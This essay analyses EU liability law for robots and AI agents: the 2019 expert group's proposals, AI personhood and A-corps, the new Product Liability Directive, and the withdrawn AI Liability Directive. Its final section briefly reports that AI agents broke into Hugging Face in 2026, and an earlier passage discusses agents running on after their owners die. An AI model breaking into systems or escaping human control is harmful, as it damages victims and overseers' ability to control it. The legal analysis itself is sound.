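The second purpose is the effect the experts objected to. Bertolini was thinking of firms that provide a service together and need a way to share revenues and losses, while the experts were thinking of the victim. Bertolini's first purpose would also help victims, because they could sue one entity without first working out which firm was to blame. The experts wanted to achieve this by making the firms jointly liable, which avoids the cap. In October 2020, three months after the study, Parliament itself opposed legal personality.

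### AI agents that nobody controls

Since 2025 the debate has moved from robots to software agents that work online for long periods with little supervision. These agents make it harder to defend the experts' premise that a person or company is responsible for every machine.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no one to sue. They suggest that courts could seize the agent's capital, much as a court can arrest and sell a ship to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. The experts wrote that harm can "generally" be attributed to existing persons. This case is an exception, and a new rule for individuals would not help because there is no individual to apply it to. But the victim could recover only what the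 agent had. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI person without assets would not be worth suing, and that if someone had copied it, a court would have to decide which copy was liable.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose to solve the copying problem with an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Every legally valid act would need the company's digital certificate, so the number of copies at work would not matter. A public record would show who owns the company. They argue that making humans liable is not enough, because owners cannot watch everything their agents do. An agent that needs money and computing power for its goals would have its own reason to avoid incurring damages.

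If they are right, personality would change how the machine behaves, so it would be more than a formality even when the fund is large enough. The experts did not consider this possibility. It depends on a prediction about how future agents will respond to incentives, which nobody has yet tested on a working A-corp.

The experts' objection about compensation still applies to the A-corp, however. Its owners would normally have limited liability, so an A-corp with 100,000 euros that causes 500,000 euros of damage would leave the victim 400,000 euros short. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could pierce the corporate veil, making the owners personally liable, when the owners have put in too little money, mixed the company's assets with their own or used the company to hide fraud. Owners would also be liable for harm that they ordered or caused by their own negligence. When no human could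 reasonably have prevented the harm, Arbel and colleagues think it may be unfair and pointless to make the owners pay. But the victim, who could not have prevented the harm either, would then bear any loss that the A-corp could not cover.

Other recent proposals keep a human liable. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) combines legal personality with a holding company and ultimate human liability. This protects victims, but personality then adds little to their compensation. *Operational Agency* (2026) rejects personality because it could shield developers, and proposes rules of evidence for tracing harm to the people whose choices the system carried out. Arbel and colleagues would themselves accept unlimited liability for owners if experience showed it was needed. The owner would then pay the missing 400,000 euros, much as the experts recommended in 2019.

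## The liability rules the experts proposed instead and what became law

The case against electronic personality holds only if people or companies pay for the damage robots cause, and most of the experts' 34 findings are about how to make them pay. Several resemble rules in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The experts' main proposal for robots in public places, strict liability for operators, has not become EU law.

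### Good claims that fail in court

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought national laws already gave victims at least basic protection. The experts worried more about people who have a good claim but cannot prove it. In one of their examples, a smoke detector stays silent during a fire. Anyone who opens the device can see bad wiring, but an expert has to work through the code to find a fault in the software. The fault is even harder to find when the software learns on its own or receives updates from several firms.

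Courts mostly treat proof as all or nothing. In most of continental Europe, a judge must be nearly certain that the device caused the harm, while common law countries require a probability above 50%. A victim whose evidence falls just short of the standard gets nothing, however careless the defendant was.

The experts also compared machines with people doing the same work. A hospital may have to pay for the mistakes of a surgeon it employs, but if a surgical robot makes a similar mistake that nobody could have foreseen, the patient may get nothing. The experts thought replacing a worker with a machine should not leave the victim worse off, and they called this principle "functional equivalence".

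### Who pays when a robot hurts someone in the street

The experts wanted operators to be strictly liable for technology that typically causes significant harm, which for the time being meant mainly machines that move around in public. They reasoned that someone hit by a delivery robot should have as strong a claim as someone hit by an equally dangerous car, and did not think a technology's novelty was enough to justify strict liability. They had in mind objects above "a certain minimum weight" and speed, but gave no figures. Smart home appliances would typically not qualify. Stationary robots in hospitals and factories might not either, because they endanger few people, and contracts or workers' compensation schemes already protect those people.

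The experts argued at length over whether the owner or the producer should carry this liability. Once software drives the vehicle, malfunctions will cause most accidents, and the producer is best placed to prevent them. But the owner still decides when and where to use the machine, and would pay for the producer's insurance anyway through a higher price. The experts chose the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from running the machine, because that could be either the owner or the producer.

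A self-driving car may have two operators. The frontend operator is the person who owns the car and tells it where to go. The backend operator is the company that keeps updating the maps and software and decides when the car needs maintenance. Strict liability would fall on whichever has more control. An injured cyclist would struggle to determine which one that is, so the experts suggested that legislators name the liable operator in advance. For highly automated cars, it could be the company that runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

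### Updates and robot surgeons

The experts wanted to end the 1985 directive's focus on the moment of sale and make producers liable for defects that appear later, as long as they still control the updates. Producers would be liable for missing safety updates as well as faulty ones.

The experts also wanted to remove the development risk defence, which protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. They argued that a firm selling a machine that learns can expect unpredictable events and should bear the risk because it profits from that design.

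The experts proposed a different rule for the surgical robot. Employers are often liable for harm their staff cause, and the experts wanted anyone who uses a machine in place of a human helper to be liable in the same way. A court would at first judge the robot by human standards, so an incision twice as long as a surgeon's would count as misconduct. Once robots outperform surgeons, the court would compare the robot with other robots on the market.

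This proposal tied the hospital's liability to existing national rules on employers, which differ widely, so the hospital might not always be liable, although the experts wrote that it should be "in any case". In Germany, an employer can avoid such liability by showing that it chose and supervised the worker carefully. A German hospital that had bought a good robot and supervised it might also avoid liability, unless the patient could rely on her contract.

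### Logs and easier proof

Producers would have to build in a way to record what the machine does, where this is proportionate and the records are typically essential for explaining an accident. The experts would require logs in self-driving cars but not in a talking doll, because the doll would have to record children's conversations. If the log were missing, or the defendant refused to show it to the victim, the court would presume that it would have confirmed what the victim was trying to prove, though the defendant could present evidence to the contrary.

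The experts kept the general rule that victims must prove what caused their harm, but they listed reasons for relaxing it. In one of their examples, a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian and nobody knows why. To use invented probabilities, the cause might be an update the retailer missed (35%), an employee overloading the robot (30%), or hackers, teenagers or something else (35%). No single cause is more likely than not, but the retailer is responsible for the first two, which add up to 65%. The experts would therefore make the retailer prove that neither of them caused the accident.

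The burden of proof would also shift when a defendant had broken a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or when proving fault or a defect would be disproportionately difficult or expensive.

### The robot that left the factory

The experts' sixth illustration combines several of these rules. A robot carrying heavy parts around a factory leaves its path when its sensors malfunction, drives out of the building and runs into a passer-by on the street. The experts thought the passer-by should be able to claim compensation from the factory without proving that anyone there was at fault, even if the law on motor vehicles does not apply.

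The type of claim determines what she would have to prove. The first two rows follow the account of existing law in the European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

| Type of claim | Defendant | What the passer-by must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The factory | Her injury, carelessness by the factory or its staff, and that the carelessness caused the injury |
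| Product liability under the 1985 directive | The robot's producer | Her injury, a defect in the robot, and that the defect caused the injury |
| Operator liability, as the experts proposed it | The factory | Her injury, and that the running of the robot caused it |

Suppose the robot's log would show whether staff had ignored a sensor warning that morning. Under current law, the passer-by may lose a fault claim without the log, although some courts already hold missing evidence against the party who should have kept it. Under the experts' proposal, if the factory refused to hand over the log, the court would presume that staff had ignored a warning. If the robot had never kept a log, the factory would still have to pay but could recover the money from the producer. Under operator liability, the passer-by would barely need the log, because she would not have to prove carelessness or a defect.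 The log would matter mostly in the later dispute between the factory and the producer.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Parliament had recommended compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robot. The Expert Group agreed only for risks that are frequent or severe and where operators probably could not cover the losses themselves. New technologies are hard to insure because insurers price a risk from past claims. If insurance is compulsory and no company will sell it, the requirement in effect bans the machine. The experts suggested that a cap on liability might make some risks insurable, although they had objected to electronic personality partly because it would cap what victims receive.

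The experts were less enthusiastic about compensation funds. They thought new kinds of fund would be unnecessary if the liability rules worked. They wanted a fund only to back up compulsory insurance, covering accidents in which the machine is uninsured or cannot be identified, as funds already do for cars. They added their own suggestion that people seriously injured by a cyber-attack might receive compensation on the same basis as victims of violent crime.

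### Bertolini and Episcopo's objections

Andrea Bertolini, who wrote the 2020 study for JURI, and Francesca Episcopo criticised the experts' proposals in a 2021 article. They argued that "artificial intelligence and other emerging digital technologies" is too broad a class for a single set of rules. A robotic prosthesis controlled by its wearer has little in common with a trading algorithm. They preferred separate rules for each class of technology, as the EU already had for drones.

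The criticism is fair for the experts' rules on logs, updates and proof, because these cover all "emerging digital technologies", a term the experts took from the Commission's 2018 staff paper without narrowing it. But the experts had also written that no single solution could suit every technology, and they limited strict liability to a small group of machines.

Bertolini and Episcopo's objection to the line between high and low risk is more damaging. The experts wrote that the significance of harm depends on how often it might happen and how bad it might be, but they set no threshold for either. If a robot lawnmower injures the child next door, the fact that it works in a private garden counts against strict liability. But the factory robot also worked on private premises, and the experts wanted strict liability there. The mower is lighter and slower, but nobody can say whether it is light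 and slow enough to avoid strict liability until a judge decides after the accident.

The experts gave legislators poor criteria, even if legislators were to draw up the precise list themselves. Bertolini and Episcopo pointed out that a smart home system can burn down a house with guests inside, and that medical software can do severe harm without moving.

Their third complaint was that the experts relied too much on national law, so victims would fare differently from one country to the next. The complaint is fair on proving causation, where the experts offered only guidance because they did not want to interfere with national court procedure. It is less fair on proving fault, where the experts called for a clear rule so that national laws would converge.

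Bertolini and Episcopo also thought that the experts' proposal for operator liability added another defendant without explaining how the operator's liability fits with the producer's. But the experts had explained that the victim could claim from either, and that whichever paid could try to recover money from the other. Bertolini and Episcopo wanted a single, obvious defendant for each technology, which would be simpler for the victim.

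### The Commission asks and Parliament answers

In its February 2020 report, COM(2020) 64, the European Commission agreed with most of the experts' analysis of the problems but did not commit to any of their solutions. It asked for views on strict liability for AI with "a specific risk profile", and on linking this to compulsory insurance. For all other AI, it was considering whether to change the burden of proof. It also suggested clarifying how the Product Liability Directive applied to software and to products that change after sale.

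Alongside vehicles, drones and delivery robots, the Commission mentioned services such as traffic management and the control of power networks, which the experts had not listed as candidates for strict liability.

Parliament was more decisive. In October 2020 it adopted a resolution by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, on civil liability for AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the later proposal, members called for common EU rules and for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Parliament had left the choice of liability rule to the Commission in 2017, but it now chose one close to what the experts had proposed.

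### The AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a replacement for the Product Liability Directive and a new AI Liability Directive. Neither included strict liability for operators. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people bringing fault claims by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. The passer-by at the factory would still have needed to show that somebody had been careless.

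Work on the proposal stopped while the EU negotiated the AI Act, and the Commission sent a revised text in July 2024. National governments had shown little interest from the start, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and some people doubted that the proposal was needed once the new product liability rules covered software. Voss, who was steering it through JURI, thought enough gaps remained to justify it, but Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament.

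The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American pressure may have contributed but points out that the proposal was already in trouble. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, as the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) shows. JURI had planned to vote in January 2026, so the full Parliament never voted on the text.

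IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports another reason from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, who argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states. That is a reasonable argument for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state and which a study for Parliament had recommended in 2024. Having no EU law does little to address her concern, because fault liability remains almost entirely a national matter.

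### What the new Product Liability Directive took from the experts

The other 2022 proposal became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 law and contains much of what the experts proposed for producers.

| The experts' proposal | Position in EU law |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators | Not adopted |
| Liability for machines used in place of human helpers | Not adopted |
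| Software treated as a product | Adopted |
| Producer liable for defects from later updates | Adopted, including for missing safety updates |
| No development risk defence | Defence kept, but member states can exclude it in some cases |
| Logging duty, with a presumption if the log is missing | Presumption only if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds |
| Easier proof | Adopted for defective products only |
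| Compulsory insurance | No new duty |
| Compensation funds | Left to member states |

The directive would help the passer-by outside the factory a good deal if she sued the robot's producer. She would still have to prove her injury. But a court must presume a defect when an obvious malfunction causes damage in ordinary circumstances, and a transport robot that drives out into the street has obviously malfunctioned. The court must also presume that the defect caused her injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. The producer can try to rebut both presumptions.

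Her claim becomes difficult if the producer shows that the sensors were probably sound when it sold the robot and wore out later. The producer remains liable for software and updates under its control, but not for a part that the factory failed to maintain. She would then have to sue the factory and prove carelessness under national law. Under operator liability, she would not have had to prove carelessness, because the factory would have owed her compensation however the sensors had failed.

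The rule on evidence is also narrower than the experts wanted. Courts presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Failing to build in a log does not trigger this presumption, because a log that was never kept is not at anyone's disposal. The passer-by could rely on another presumption, for claimants who face excessive difficulties with proof, but she would have to show that a defect was at least likely. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but it does not require courts to presume anything in a victim's favour when a log is missing.

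### The start date and the national laws

As first published, the directive applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old law covered only those placed on the market before that date. Neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December. A correction published on 7 May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". The 1985 rules will still cover products placed on the market before 9 December, so for years the law that applies to an accident will depend on when the machine was first placed on the market.

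Member states also have until 9 December to pass their own laws, and at least one, Austria, looks certain to be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament, although consultation on a draft had closed on 12 November. In Germany, Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules were expected to cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

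The directive binds governments, so an injured person generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its new law, Austrian courts can only interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

### Calls for a new liability law in 2026

AI agents have revived the debate over liability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in Parliament on 22 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted an act that also covers harm done while companies develop and test AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied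 that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Virkkunen had taken the same position at a summit in Dublin the week before. But the AI Act does not settle who compensates a victim. The new Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under it for their injuries and losses, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The operator liability that the experts proposed in 2019 would probably not have helped either, because they designed it for heavy machines moving through public places.
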